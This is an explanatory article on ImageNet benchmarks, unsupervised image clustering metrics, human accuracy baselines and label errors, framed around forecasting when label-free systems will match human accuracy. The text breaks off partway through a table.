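# Forecasting when machines will match humans at classifying images without labels

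## What it means to classify images without labels

Image classification means assigning a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. Since about 2012, most of the progress has come from neural networks that learn from examples. Usually, a person has given each training photograph a label, which is the name of its category. Training on labeled images is called supervised learning, and systems trained this way passed the usual estimate of human accuracy in 2015. It is harder to forecast when systems will do the same without labels, partly because researchers use "without labels" to describe several quite different setups.

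### ImageNet and a photograph of a whippet

ImageNet is the standard test of whether a machine can classify a picture, such as a photograph of a whippet, a small, slender dog of the greyhound type, lying on a couch. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the test in detail. The benchmark has 1,281,167 training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs, which researchers keep out of training and use for scoring. Each photograph belongs to one of 1,000 classes, 120 of which are dog breeds. The benchmark is a subset of a larger collection, also called ImageNet, that has about 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. "ImageNet" on its own usually means the subset.

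The organisers chose the label "whippet" before they found the photograph. They started from a list of nouns and typed each one into image search engines, along with variants such as "whippet dog" and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look at each result beside a definition of the word and decide whether the picture showed the thing. They kept a picture if a convincing majority agreed that it did. So the people who saw the dog on the couch didn't have to name it and only had to confirm that it was a whippet.

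A trained classifier gives each of the 1,000 classes a score. Suppose this picture is labeled "whippet", but the classifier gives "Italian greyhound" the highest score and "whippet" the second highest. The answer is wrong under top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the first guess matches the benchmark's label. It is right under top-5 accuracy, which accepts the label anywhere among the five highest scores. One argument for top-5 accuracy is that ImageNet records only one label per image, so top-1 accuracy would count "couch" as wrong even though there is a couch in the photograph.

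The famous 2015 result in the annual ImageNet contest used the lenient measure, top-5 error. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winner's top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 and 3.57% in 2015, compared with about 5% for a trained person. Work on learning without labels mostly reports top-1 accuracy or something close to it, which is stricter, so comparing its percentages with the contest's makes them look worse than they are.

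### Why anyone wants to do without labels

Labelling images costs money and takes attention. For every category, Russakovsky and colleagues had at least ten people vote on an initial sample of images to find out how much agreement that category needed. An image might need five votes to be labelled "Burmese cat" but far fewer to be labelled "cat". Most people can recognise animals and household objects like these from a definition, but labelling images in histopathology or astronomy takes specialists. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DINOv3* that images in such fields often have no accompanying text or other metadata. Facebook AI (2021), the research arm of the company now called Meta, said that nobody can label everything in the world.

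The other reason is that children learn with so few labels. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) compares a child with a system trained on more than ten million labelled examples. A child who asked one question every second would need almost four months, without sleep, to collect as many answers, and real children get far fewer. *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning* (Clerkin and Smith, 2022) analyses head-camera recordings of 87 mealtimes from 14 infants, most of them around nine months old, and tracks 40 kinds of thing whose names children learn early. On average, a given kind of thing came into view at 45% of mealtimes, and somebody said its name at 7%.

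Children may need to hear a few names to learn a category. In *Sparse labels, no problems*, LaTourrette and Waxman (2022) describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which two-year-olds saw six pictures of an invented kind of creature. Children who heard a name for all six learned the category, and those who heard a name for only the first two did just as well. Children who heard no name, or heard one only for the last two, did not learn it. A couple of early names seem to show children what to look for, so that they can then learn from the unnamed examples.

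Evidence suggests that the visual side starts much earlier. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, scanned the brains of awake infants as they looked at pictures from 12 everyday categories, and got usable data from 101 two-month-olds. In a part of the brain that supports object recognition, responses already differed by category, even after the researchers allowed for colour, size and shape. Infants of that age know no words. The study leaves open whether this structure came from two months of looking or was partly there at birth. If some was there at birth, a machine would have to learn from data what infants inherit through evolution. The human example is therefore stronger support for learning from very few labels than for learning from none.

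### Learning features and forming groups

People often run together two kinds of label-free work.

Self-supervised learning trains a network on a task made from the images themselves. In one common version, the software takes two crops from the whippet photograph, perhaps the head and the whole dog. One crop goes to a network and the other to a slowly updated copy of it, and training adjusts the network until the two outputs match. Extra terms in the training objective stop the network from producing the same output for every picture. After many millions of images, the result is a backbone, a network that turns any photograph into a list of numbers called its features. The largest model in *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023), the most widely used backbone of this sort, produces lists of 1,536 numbers. Photographs of two whippets tend to get more similar lists than photographs of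 a whippet and a teapot.

None of that is classification, because the network has no list of classes and does not identify what is on the couch.

Unsupervised image classification, also called image clustering, aims to sort unlabelled images into groups that match the classes people use. A photo of a whippet might be put in group 412, ideally with other whippets. In *Unsupervised Image Classification with Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Selection and Cluster Ensembles*, Baydar and Akbas (2025) froze a DINOv2 backbone, so that no later step changed it, and trained small classifiers on its features to put each image in the same group as the images nearest to it. Their method reached a clustering accuracy of 70.4% on ImageNet. Clustering accuracy is the share of images classified correctly when each group is matched to one class, using the matching that makes this share highest.

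Facebook AI would drop the word "unsupervised" as "ill-defined and misleading", because these systems get plenty of feedback from the data, though not from people. That objection is fair for training, but the field still needs a word for the task of sorting images, and having a good backbone is not the same as sorting them well.

### Where labels get in

Human labels can enter a supposedly label-free system at seven points, and the first comes before any training.

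A network trained on ImageNet's photographs without their labels still benefits from the people who chose the photographs. To collect pictures of whippets, for example, people searched for them and discarded the results that didn't show one. Larger training sets benefit indirectly from the same work. Oquab and colleagues started with 1.2 billion web images and selected those that looked most like images in ImageNet and other curated sets, typically four for each curated image, which gave them 142 million. They also removed near-copies of benchmark test images. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) uses about 161 million training images, of which 14 million come directly from the ImageNet collection and most of the rest from this kind of retrieval.

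Training on selected images instead of random ones improves ImageNet accuracy modestly, by about two and a half points. Oquab and colleagues trained the same network on a random 142 million web images and got 83.3%, against 85.8% with the selected images. (Both figures are top-1 accuracy with a classifier trained on labels added on top.) In a similar comparison, Siméoni and colleagues got 84.8% from raw images and 87.2% from their final mixture. Balancing the raw pool by automatic clustering, without a curated set as a guide, reached only 85.4%, while retrieval around curated sets reached 86.7%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from imitating collections that people had already sorted. The benefit also carries over to the 70.4% of Baydar and Akbas, who call their method fully unsupervised and use DINOv2 as its backbone.

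Labels can also influence the choice of settings. Any method has dozens of them, and the easy way to choose is to try several values and keep whichever scores best on labelled validation images. Oquab and colleagues say that most self-supervised methods were developed with ImageNet validation accuracy as a "debugging signal", and *Unsupervised Feature Learning by Cross-Level Instance-Group Discrimination* (2020) acknowledges that labelled data often decides such choices. Baydar and Akbas used labelled accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet to compare ten rules for how close two images must be to count as neighbours. A fixed 50 neighbours gave 87.3%, while their preferred distance threshold gave 92.3%. Thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 all came within half a point of that, so the exact value hardly mattered.

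Settings can be chosen without using labels. In *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer*, Gadetsky, Jiang and Brbić (2024) ran their grouping method with 50 combinations of settings and treated the assignments in each resulting grouping as if they were labels (pseudo-labels). They kept the grouping that a fresh classifier could best reproduce on held-out images. On 20 of 26 datasets, the chosen grouping was within 1.5 points of the best available. The results for choosing backbones without labels are less encouraging. In *Label-free Monitoring of Self-Supervised Learning Progress*, Xu (2024) found that label-free measures of clustering quality tracked labelled accuracy for only some of the training methods tested.

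The number of classes is a third way label information can leak in. Baydar and Akbas tell their system how many groups to form, as do nearly all researchers in this field. Yamins (2025), in the Stanford lecture slides *Unsupervised Models of the Visual System*, notes that the number of clusters is the one parameter in k-means, the textbook clustering method, that comes from supervision. When Baydar and Akbas asked for 120 groups on the 100-class subset, accuracy was still 92.3%. With 80 groups it dropped to 77.6%, but most of that drop was unavoidable because 80 groups can cover at most 80 of the 100 equally common classes.

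Knowing the correct number of groups does not tell a system which grouping people have in mind, though. CIFAR-100 is a set of tiny images in 100 classes, which its makers also merged into 20 broader ones. On the same pictures, the method scored 88.1% with the 100 classes and 74.2% with the 20. The broad classes combine things that look very different (cloud, forest, mountain and sea are all "outdoor scenes"), and a system cannot tell from the pixels that people chose to group them. ImageNet has the opposite problem, because it separates some classes that look alike. A system could sensibly group whippets with Italian greyhounds, and it would score lower for doing so.

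Labels contribute by far the most when researchers use them to train a classifier on top of the network. In a linear probe, researchers freeze the backbone and train a simple classifier on its features with all 1.28 million labels. Oquab and colleagues reach 86.5% top-1 this way with their largest model and 86.3% with the next size down. Baydar and Akbas used a backbone of that smaller size for their 70.4%. The two scoring methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that labels at this step add about 16 points. Headlines tend to omit the use of labels. Facebook AI announced that a network trained on a billion unlabelled Instagram images had reached 84.2% on ImageNet, but it reached that figure after further training on ImageNet's labels.

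Captions are a fifth way for labels to enter training. Some systems learn from photographs paired with the text found beside them on the web, and a caption like "my whippet asleep on the sofa" is effectively a label. Baydar and Akbas therefore leave such systems out of their comparison, while others count them as label-free because nobody wrote the captions to serve as labels.

A system may also have seen labelled images of other classes. In novel class discovery, it trains on labelled photographs of some dog breeds, such as beagles, collies and pugs, and then has to group photographs of breeds it has no labels for, such as whippets. It learns from the labels that breed counts as a difference and that pose and furniture do not, because the pixels alone do not determine which differences count.

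Last, a person, or a program with access to the labels, has to name the groups, deciding for example that group 412 is the whippet group. Researchers normally use a program, which relies on the labels of the same validation images they use to score the system. This is the hardest point to object to, because any comparison with ImageNet's classes needs some such step, and a person could do it by looking at a few pictures from each of 1,000 groups. Even so, the program matches groups to classes in the way most favourable to the system.

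"When will machines reach human level without labels?" is therefore several questions, one for each choice of which of these seven sources of label information to allow. A system that adds a classifier trained on labels may already have passed a human score that a system given only unlabelled images and the number of classes, 1,000, is still well short of.

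## How accuracy is scored when the system has no class names

A system that sorts photographs without labels outputs only group numbers, so a program has to match the groups to classes before anyone can score it. The matching rules can change the score substantially.

### Matching groups to classes

The calculation, as *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) sets it out, starts with a table of counts. Write n(k, j) for the number of photographs in group k whose label is class j. A matching π gives every group a different class. Clustering accuracy is the score under the best matching:

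accuracy = max over π of [ n(1, π(1)) + n(2, π(2)) + … + n(K, π(K)) ] / N

Here N is the number of photographs and K is the number of groups, which equals the number of classes.

Suppose a system sorts 10 cats, 10 dogs and 10 birds into three groups:

| | Cats | Dogs | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Group B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Group C | 1 | 1 | 9 |

There are six possible matchings. The best one pairs A with "cat", B with "dog" and C with "bird", which makes 8 + 6 + 9 = 23 of the 30 images correct, or 76.7%. With the worst matching, 2 images are correct.

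That case is easy because each group has a different commonest class. Now take a second system, which puts all the cats and all the birds in group A and splits the dogs, six in group B and four in group C. Only one of B and C can have the name "dog". Researchers settle such conflicts with the Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955 and named after two Hungarian mathematicians whose work it used. It goes like this:

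1. Turn counts into costs by subtracting each count from the largest one, 10. In the order cat, dog, bird, row A becomes 0, 10, 0, row B becomes 10, 4, 10 and row C becomes 10, 6, 10.
2. Subtract the smallest number in each row from the whole row, then do the same for columns (which changes nothing here). The rows are now A: 0, 10, 0; B: 6, 0, 6; C: 4, 0, 4.
3. Look for three zeros with one in every row and one in every column. There is no such set yet, because B and C each have a single zero and both are under "dog".
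4. Cross out all the zeros with as few lines as possible, in this case row A and the dog column. The smallest number left is 4. Subtract it from every number not crossed out and add it where the two lines meet. The rows become A: 0, 14, 0; B: 2, 0, 2; C: 0, 0, 0.
5. Try step 3 again. This time it works, with B as "dog", A as "cat" and C as "bird". (Swapping the names of A and C does equally well.)

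The score is 10 + 6 + 0 = 16 of 30, or 53.3%. All four dogs in group C count as errors, even though the group contains only dogs.

With 1,000 groups there are 1000! possible matchings, a number with 2,568 digits, so no computer could try them all. The number of steps in the Hungarian method grows only with the cube of the number of groups, so ImageNet takes about a billion steps, which a computer can do easily.

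Choosing the best match between groups and class names after the system has sorted the images raises its score slightly. By a rough calculation, randomly sorting ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs into 1,000 groups would score about 3%, while randomly guessing class names would score 0.1%. This advantage nearly disappears when the grouping is good, because each group then has one obvious name.

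### More groups than classes

One-to-one matching leaves some groups unnamed when there are more groups than classes. The usual alternative is a majority vote, in which each group takes the name of its most common class and several groups may share a name. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering*, a page from a 2008 textbook, calls the resulting score purity and warns that it is 100% if every item has its own group. A system that put each of the 30 animals in its own group would therefore score 100% despite having learned nothing about cats, dogs or birds.

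Nobody submits that as a result, but milder versions are published. *Self-Supervised Learning for Large-Scale Unsupervised Image Clustering* (2020) tests the same network on ImageNet with 1,000 groups and with 1,500, and accuracy rises from 39.1% to 46.0%. OpenCodePapers' *unsupervised-image-classification-on-imagenet*, a public leaderboard, lists both figures in one column. The 1,500-group entry ranks above four other methods that all score higher than the 1,000-group entry.

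Extra groups don't always help this much. In *SCAN*, Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues (2020) doubled the number of groups on three sets of small images. Accuracy rose from 45.9% to 55.1% on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, stayed level on a second set and fell slightly on a third. They warned that the comparison was "not entirely fair", since the doubled version used many-to-one matching. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) uses "ACC" for both matching rules, with Hungarian matching for most systems and each group matched to its most common class for one.

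### Scores that need no matching

Two other scores usually appear beside accuracy, and neither requires anyone to name the groups.

Normalised mutual information, or NMI, measures how much of the uncertainty about a photograph's class disappears once you know its group. With three equally common classes, the uncertainty at the start (the entropy of the classes, H(C)) is log2 3, or 1.58 bits. For the first system above, knowing the group removes 0.67 bits of it. This is the mutual information, I(G; C), which sums p(g, c) × log2[ p(g, c) / (p(g) p(c)) ] over all pairs of a group g and a class c. Dividing by the average of the two entropies puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

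NMI = 2 × I(G; C) / [ H(G) + H(C) ] = 2 × 0.67 / (1.57 + 1.58) = 0.43

The adjusted Rand index, or ARI, looks at pairs. Thirty photographs make 435 pairs, and a grouping agrees with the labels about a pair if both put the two photographs together or both keep them apart. The plain Rand index is the share of pairs on which they agree, which is 75% here. It is useless on ImageNet, where almost every pair belongs apart and a random grouping would score 99.8%. The adjusted version subtracts what chance would produce. The first system puts 82 pairs together that belong together. Chance would give 42.8, and the maximum in the formula is 136.5, the average of the number of pairs the system puts together (138) and the number the labels put together (135). So

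ARI = (82 − 42.8) / (136.5 − 42.8) = 0.42

A random grouping scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

For the same 30 animals, the four scores come out like this:

| | First system | Second system | One photograph per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one-to-one matching | 76.7% | 53.3% | 10.0% |
| Accuracy, majority vote | 76.7% | 66.7% | 100% |
| NMI | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| ARI | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

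The first system has much higher accuracy, the second has much higher NMI, and they tie on ARI. The second system's NMI is high because its groups B and C are pure and splitting a class lowers NMI only slightly. The useless grouping in the last column also has a higher NMI than the first system, which sorted 23 of 30 animals correctly.

That last result contradicts the textbook page, which says the division in the formula keeps NMI low when every item has its own group. The division does lower the score, but often not by much. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, one photograph per group gives an NMI of 0.78. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) traces the bias to two causes. The mutual information leaves out the information in the table of counts itself, which can be large when there are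 many groups, and the division makes the score depend on the entropy of the system's own output. In the paper's tests of algorithms that find communities in networks, the bias changed which algorithm looked best.

ImageNet results show the same problem. *VLM4Cluster* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 clustering methods on features from a single backbone trained on captioned images. The weakest method had an NMI of 64.2% but an accuracy of only 29.1% and an ARI of 11.9%. The method with the best NMI, 78.1%, was not the most accurate. On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set with only ten photographs per class, that method's accuracy fell from 53.2% to 46.6% while its NMI rose to 80.1%, probably because NMI tends to rise when there are few photographs per group, as it does in the one-photograph case.

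Accuracy with one-to-one matching is therefore the score to use for comparing systems with people. ARI is a good check on it, particularly when someone has raised the number of groups. In the 1,500-group experiment, accuracy rose by seven points, but ARI rose only from 22.8% to 23.9%.

### One class of dogs or 120

All of these scores use ImageNet's classes as the correct answer, but there is no single correct way to sort a collection of photographs. Dogs could be one class, a handful (hounds, terriers, toys), or ImageNet's 120 breeds, and someone with other interests might sort the pictures into indoor and outdoor scenes.

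Suppose a system puts all the dogs together and sorts the other 880 classes perfectly. The validation photographs include 6,000 dogs, 50 of each breed. One-to-one matching assigns the dog group to a single breed, so 50 dogs count as right and 5,950 as wrong. Accuracy is 88.1%, though most people would see no mistake in the grouping. NMI is 0.96. ARI is only 0.12, because the dog group contains about 18 million pairs of photographs and nearly all of them pair dogs of different breeds. A system that also kept the dogs together but had to form exactly 1,000 groups would probably have lower accuracy, since it would have to split classes such as teapots to fill the other 119 groups.

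When Van Gansbeke and colleagues trained on all of ImageNet, their system grouped different primates together, although the labels separate chimpanzees, baboons and langurs. Most of its errors stayed within a broad category such as dogs or snakes. They argue that there is no single correct way to categorise these images, and that even a person would struggle to sort them into ImageNet's classes without knowing the classes beforehand. They are surely right, since few people would choose on their own to divide photographs of dogs into 120 groups, as ImageNet does.

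A low score can come from bad vision, from missing information about which grouping people had in mind, or from both. An experiment by Baydar and Akbas helps to separate the two causes. Their method groups each image with its neighbours, and in one test they replaced the neighbours it had found with images that truly shared a label. On the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 97.1% with the same backbone and the same pictures. The features were good enough to support the grouping people had chosen, but the method had lacked information about what that grouping was. On the 100 narrower classes, the same change added only four points.

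One response is to ask for several groupings at once. *NEST* (Zhang, Aoi and Mishne, 2026) trains a single list of features so that the first few support a coarse grouping and the full list supports a fine one. The tests use data with more than one accepted set of classes, including CIFAR-100 (20 and 100 classes) and mouse brain cells (4, 23 and 133 types). The method works without class labels, but someone must still supply the number of groups at each level.

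### Scores that use labels on purpose

Most published figures for self-supervised networks come from a different kind of test, in which researchers use labels to measure how good the backbone's features are. They commonly do this in one of four ways.

The nearest-neighbour score involves no further training. A program stores the features of all 1.28 million labelled training photographs. For each new photograph, it finds the training photographs with the most similar features, say the closest 20, and takes a vote among their labels. *Using Representation Expressiveness and Learnability to Evaluate Self-Supervised Learning Methods* (2022) uses this score to rank 28 trained networks, on the grounds that it closely tracks the linear probe and takes less computing.

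A linear probe leaves the backbone frozen and learns one weight per feature for every class. The score for "whippet" is the weighted sum of the photograph's features, plus a constant, and the class with the highest score is the answer. With 1,536 features and 1,000 classes, the probe learns about 1.5 million weights from the labels. Early versions used the labels to train more of the network. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) describes a protocol that freezes the lower part of the network and retrains all of its top layers on ImageNet's labels. Accuracy figures from that period therefore don't always come from a linear probe in the modern sense.

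Fine-tuning continues training on labelled photographs and may change every weight in the network, so self-supervised learning supplies only the starting weights. A network fine-tuned on all of ImageNet has been trained on the same labels as an ordinary supervised one.

The fourth test limits the labels, most often to 1% of the training set, which is about 12,800 photographs, or 13 per class. Researchers may train a probe on these photographs or fine-tune the network on them, and some also use the fine-tuned network to label more images. *A survey on Semi-, Self- and Unsupervised Learning for Image Classification* (2020) describes a three-step version called SimCLRv2. A large network trains without labels, is fine-tuned on the small labelled set, and then assigns pseudo-labels to all the remaining images, which are used to train a second network. With 1% of the labels, the second network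 trains on over a million class assignments, although people supplied only about 12,800 labels.

### Counting the label information

Counting the possible choices gives an upper limit on how much information each of these scores takes from the labels. Picking one of M options takes log2 M bits. A one-to-one matching is one of 1000! options, so it can carry at most log2(1000!), or about 8,530 bits. Each of the 1,281,167 training labels is one of 1,000 options, or just under 10 bits.

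| What the labels do | Most they can contribute |
|---|---|
| Give the number of classes | about 10 bits |
| Match 1,000 groups to 1,000 names, one-to-one | about 8,500 bits |
| Name 1,500 groups by majority vote | about 15,000 bits |
| Train on 1% of the labels | about 128,000 bits |
| Name 50,000 groups of one photograph each | about 498,000 bits |
| Nearest neighbours, linear probe or fine-tuning with all labels | about 12.8 million bits |

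A linear probe can therefore use about 1,500 times as much label information as the matching does. The table also shows why majority voting goes wrong. As the number of groups grows, the naming step supplies more of the answers, and with one photograph per group it supplies every label in the validation set.

The real amounts are smaller than these upper limits, because once good features have put the whippets close together, the thousandth whippet label adds very little to the first ten. Bits are also a poor guide to how much a piece of information helps. The number of classes takes only about ten bits, yet *Unsupervised High-level Feature Learning by Ensemble Projection for Semi-supervised Image Classification* (2016) describes the task as "weakly-supervised" once that number is supplied. The count also covers only labels used in the last steps, so it omits information people added earlier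 by choosing the training photographs or writing captions for them.

### Which scores to compare

Clustering accuracy with 1,000 groups and one-to-one matching and top-1 accuracy both measure the share of validation photographs that end up with the benchmark's label, so it is reasonable to compare the clustering score with a person's top-1 score on the same photographs. A higher clustering score would be strong evidence that the system classifies at least as well as the person, because the matching gives it at most 8,500 bits of help and it isn't told that the benchmark separates dog breeds. If the clustering score is lower, the system may have poor vision or may have divided the photographs into different classes from the benchmark's, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

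A linear probe's top-1 accuracy can also be compared with a person's, but it supports a weaker claim. It shows that the features separate the classes once over a million labels have been used to learn the boundaries. Probe and nearest-neighbour scores can be roughly compared with each other, while fine-tuned scores are best compared with other fine-tuned scores and with supervised networks. Results from 1% of the labels are also best compared with each other. Van Gansbeke and colleagues did compare their label-free 39.9% with such results, and it beat a network trained only on the 1% (25.4%) but lost to a self-supervised one fine-tuned on it (48.3%). That comparison is fair if the reader knows that the label-free score comes from matching clusters to classes, while the other two come from training on labels.

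NMI and ARI scores should never be compared with human accuracy. They can be compared between systems only when the images and classes are the same. For NMI, the number of groups should also be the same.

Even comparing two clustering accuracies can mislead. Hu and colleagues re-ran all 17 methods because earlier papers had copied each other's published figures despite differences in backbone, image size and the division into training and test images. The OpenCodePapers leaderboard also mixes backbones. Its top entry, at 72.9%, uses one trained on captions, while most of the entries below it do not. Novel class discovery uses the same accuracy formula but may apply it to different images. *VLM-NCD* (Su, Wei and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports one accuracy for all the unlabelled images, including those from classes the system has seen with labels, and separate accuracies for the old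 and new classes. Only the accuracy for new classes measures how well a system groups images from classes it has no labels for.

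## How accurate people are on ImageNet

In 2015, image classifiers passed the human benchmark of 5.1% top-5 error, which is one person's score on 1,500 photographs. Later researchers tested more people and used a better measure of accuracy. Others checked ImageNet's labels and found many of them wrong, which limits how well any person or machine can score.

### One person's 5.1%

Andrej Karpathy, who worked in the Stanford lab that ran the ImageNet contest, competed against GoogLeNet, the network that won for Google in 2014. GoogLeNet had a top-5 error of 6.7%, and *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (Karpathy, 2014) explains that this figure meant little without a human score for comparison.

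In the test Russakovsky and colleagues describe, a web page showed one photograph beside a list of all 1,000 classes, with similar classes next to each other and 13 example photographs for each. The annotator could scroll through the list or search it, and picked five classes. People who tried this without practice often missed the right answer because they didn't know it was on the list, so the annotators practised on other images first. Karpathy practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, while a second annotator practised on 100 and labelled 258. They averaged about one image a minute, though a dog, bird or monkey could take several minutes.

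Karpathy's top-5 error was 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. The second annotator's was 12.0%, against 5.8% for GoogLeNet.

Karpathy and GoogLeNet made different mistakes. Of Karpathy's 76 errors, 28 were confusions between similar animals, 18 came from not knowing that a class existed, and 12 were on pictures with many objects. Another four came from having seen too few examples (someone who has seen 13 black Kelpies may rule out a brown one). GoogLeNet made 102 errors, and only seven were confusions between similar animals. It had trouble with small or thin objects (22 errors), photo filters (13) and things like drawings, statues and plush toys (6), none of which caused any of Karpathy's errors. Almost half of the second annotator's errors came from failing to find the right class in the list.

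The 5.1% is a weak baseline, partly because it comes from 1,500 images, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4.1% to 6.3%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) was the first paper to announce a result better than the human one, with an error of 4.94%. That is 0.16 percentage points lower, far too small a difference to show that the machine was more accurate when the human score is uncertain by about a point. The paper warns that its result doesn't show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. Later that year, the contest winner's error of 3.57% was clearly below the interval.

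A bigger problem is that people differ in accuracy. If the second annotator had become the reference human, machines would have reached human level in 2013, when the contest winner's error was 11.7%. Combining two people's guesses can also lower the error. Both annotators labelled the same 204 images, and they both failed on only five, a combined error of 2.4%. That figure overstates human accuracy, since the pair had up to ten guesses per image instead of five, but it shows how much the human benchmark depends on who takes the test and how.

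### Five people and a stricter test

The most careful measurement is by Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They used multi-label accuracy, which allows one guess per image and counts it as correct if it matches any class that reviewers accept for that image. Unlike top-5 accuracy, it doesn't let someone who sees a turtle get credit by naming all five of ImageNet's turtle classes. It also accepts correct answers that top-1 accuracy marks wrong, such as "groom" for a wedding photograph that has a groom and a gown in the foreground but is labeled only "picket fence".

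To build the answer key, three of the authors spent three months reviewing 182,597 predictions that 72 networks had made on about 40,000 photographs. Half of the photographs came from ImageNet's validation set and half from ImageNet-V2, a newer test set that some of the same authors had collected using ImageNet's method. The three reviewers then avoided the images for six months so that they would forget them, and two authors who had never seen the images joined.

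All five trained on separate photographs of groups they found hard, such as terriers, monkeys and rays, and got immediate feedback. They also wrote a guide of about 400 pages to the finer distinctions and consulted a dog-show judge. Each then labelled the same 2,000 photographs, 1,000 from each test set, with access to the guide and 100 labelled examples of every class. The median time was 26 seconds per photograph and 36 hours for the whole job, though one person spent 40 minutes on a single photograph.

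The table gives their multi-label accuracies. The first three columns are for ImageNet's validation photographs. The "best model" is a network trained first on a billion Instagram images and then on ImageNet's labels.

| | All classes | Without dogs | Objects only | All classes, ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 91.9% | 94.2% | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 96.9% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
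| Person C | 96.2% | 98.4% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 97.3% | 98.8% | 94.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 98.7% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Best model | 95.5% | 96.0% | 95.0% | 89.6% |
| ResNet-50, a standard network | 84.2% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 75.7% |

Even after the same training, the five people's accuracies spanned more than five percentage points, so "human level" is a range of roughly 92% to 97%. The two who had never seen the images (D and E) did as well as the others, so memory probably didn't help much.

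People made most of their errors on animals. All five missed the same ten photographs, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. Everyone scored at least 97% on the 590 classes of objects, while the best model did slightly worse on objects than it did overall. All 72 networks missed the same 27 photographs, 19 of which showed objects.

People also performed more consistently across the two test sets. Nobody's accuracy changed by more than a point, while the networks lost between five and eight points. So part of a network's ImageNet score, unlike a person's, seems to depend on particular features of ImageNet's photographs. A forecast that uses only the original validation set will therefore tend to give too early a date for machines overtaking people.

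Shankar and colleagues warn that people might do better than these figures with longer training. All five people tested also co-wrote the paper, because it was hard to get anyone else to spend so much time on the task. Five people are a more varied sample than one, but these five are not typical.

Two years later, supervised systems had passed person E, the best of the five people. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, scored two newer networks on the same 1,000 validation photographs with a corrected answer key. The networks reached 97.8% and 98.6%, against 97.4% for person E. On the 590 photographs of objects, person E still beat the better network by one photograph, 99.0% to 98.8%. On animals and other organisms, person E scored 95.4% and the better network 98.4%.

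### Wrong labels and the ceiling they set

Wrong labels limit how accurate a person can appear. Russakovsky and colleagues thought about five of Karpathy's 1,500 images, or 0.3%, had wrong labels. Later estimates are much higher, probably because reviewers compared each label with the alternatives instead of looking only at images where someone's answer had differed from the label.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a trained network to flag 5,440 suspicious labels in the ImageNet validation set and showed each image to five online workers. The workers rejected or disputed 2,916 labels, or 5.8% of the set. Most workers chose the same other class for 1,428 of these images, thought both classes applied to 597, and thought neither applied to 293. They reached no majority on the remaining 598. The 5.8%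 includes some labels that were incomplete rather than wrong, and it leaves out any errors among the 44,560 images that the network didn't flag.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, rechecked the labels for the full validation set. They had networks propose classes for every photograph, kept the original label where all the networks agreed with it, and asked five people to judge the proposals for the other 24,889. They found no acceptable class for 3,163 photographs. The original label was acceptable for 90.0% of the rest, which is 84.3% of the whole set. Some networks matched the new labels, known as ReaL, better than ImageNet's original labels did.

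*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) is the newest full check of the labels. Seven trained annotators, helped by suggestions from several models, went through all 50,000 photographs and drew a box around every object from an ImageNet class that a viewer would notice at once. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of photographs that showed nothing from any ImageNet class. A third of the photographs showed more than one class. Some of the errors are obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier", but others took research to identify. The annotators traced a photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a biologist in Utah and found that the snake was a sidewinder, a North American species.

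These checks agree less than their totals suggest. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the last two and found that they agree on whether a label is right for 86% of photographs. By Guo's count, 11.1% of labels are wrong under the newer annotations and 15.7% under ReaL. Together, these figures imply that only about 6% of labels are wrong under both. Those labels are almost certainly bad, while the 14% on which the checks disagree are open to argument.

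Careful reviewers make mistakes too. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, rechecked photographs where their new labels disagreed with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Annotators, who didn't know where each answer came from, adopted or added the model's answer in about half of the disputed cases they reviewed. Vasudevan and colleagues found similar problems with the answer key from Shankar's study. One of their networks seemed to make 676 mistakes on 20,000 photographs, but a panel of five reviewers threw out 298 of them because the network's answer was acceptable or the case was unclear. About 40% of the 378 real mistakes would have been obvious to a person who knew the classes, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

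The counts in Volkov and colleagues' paper make it possible to work out a ceiling for top-1 accuracy:

| Photographs | Number | Top-1 result for a perfect observer |
|---|---|---|
| One class present, and it is the label | 28,685 | Right |
| Several classes present, including the label | 15,279 | Right only if the observer picks the same one as ImageNet |
| Label wrong, or no ImageNet class present | 6,036 | Wrong |

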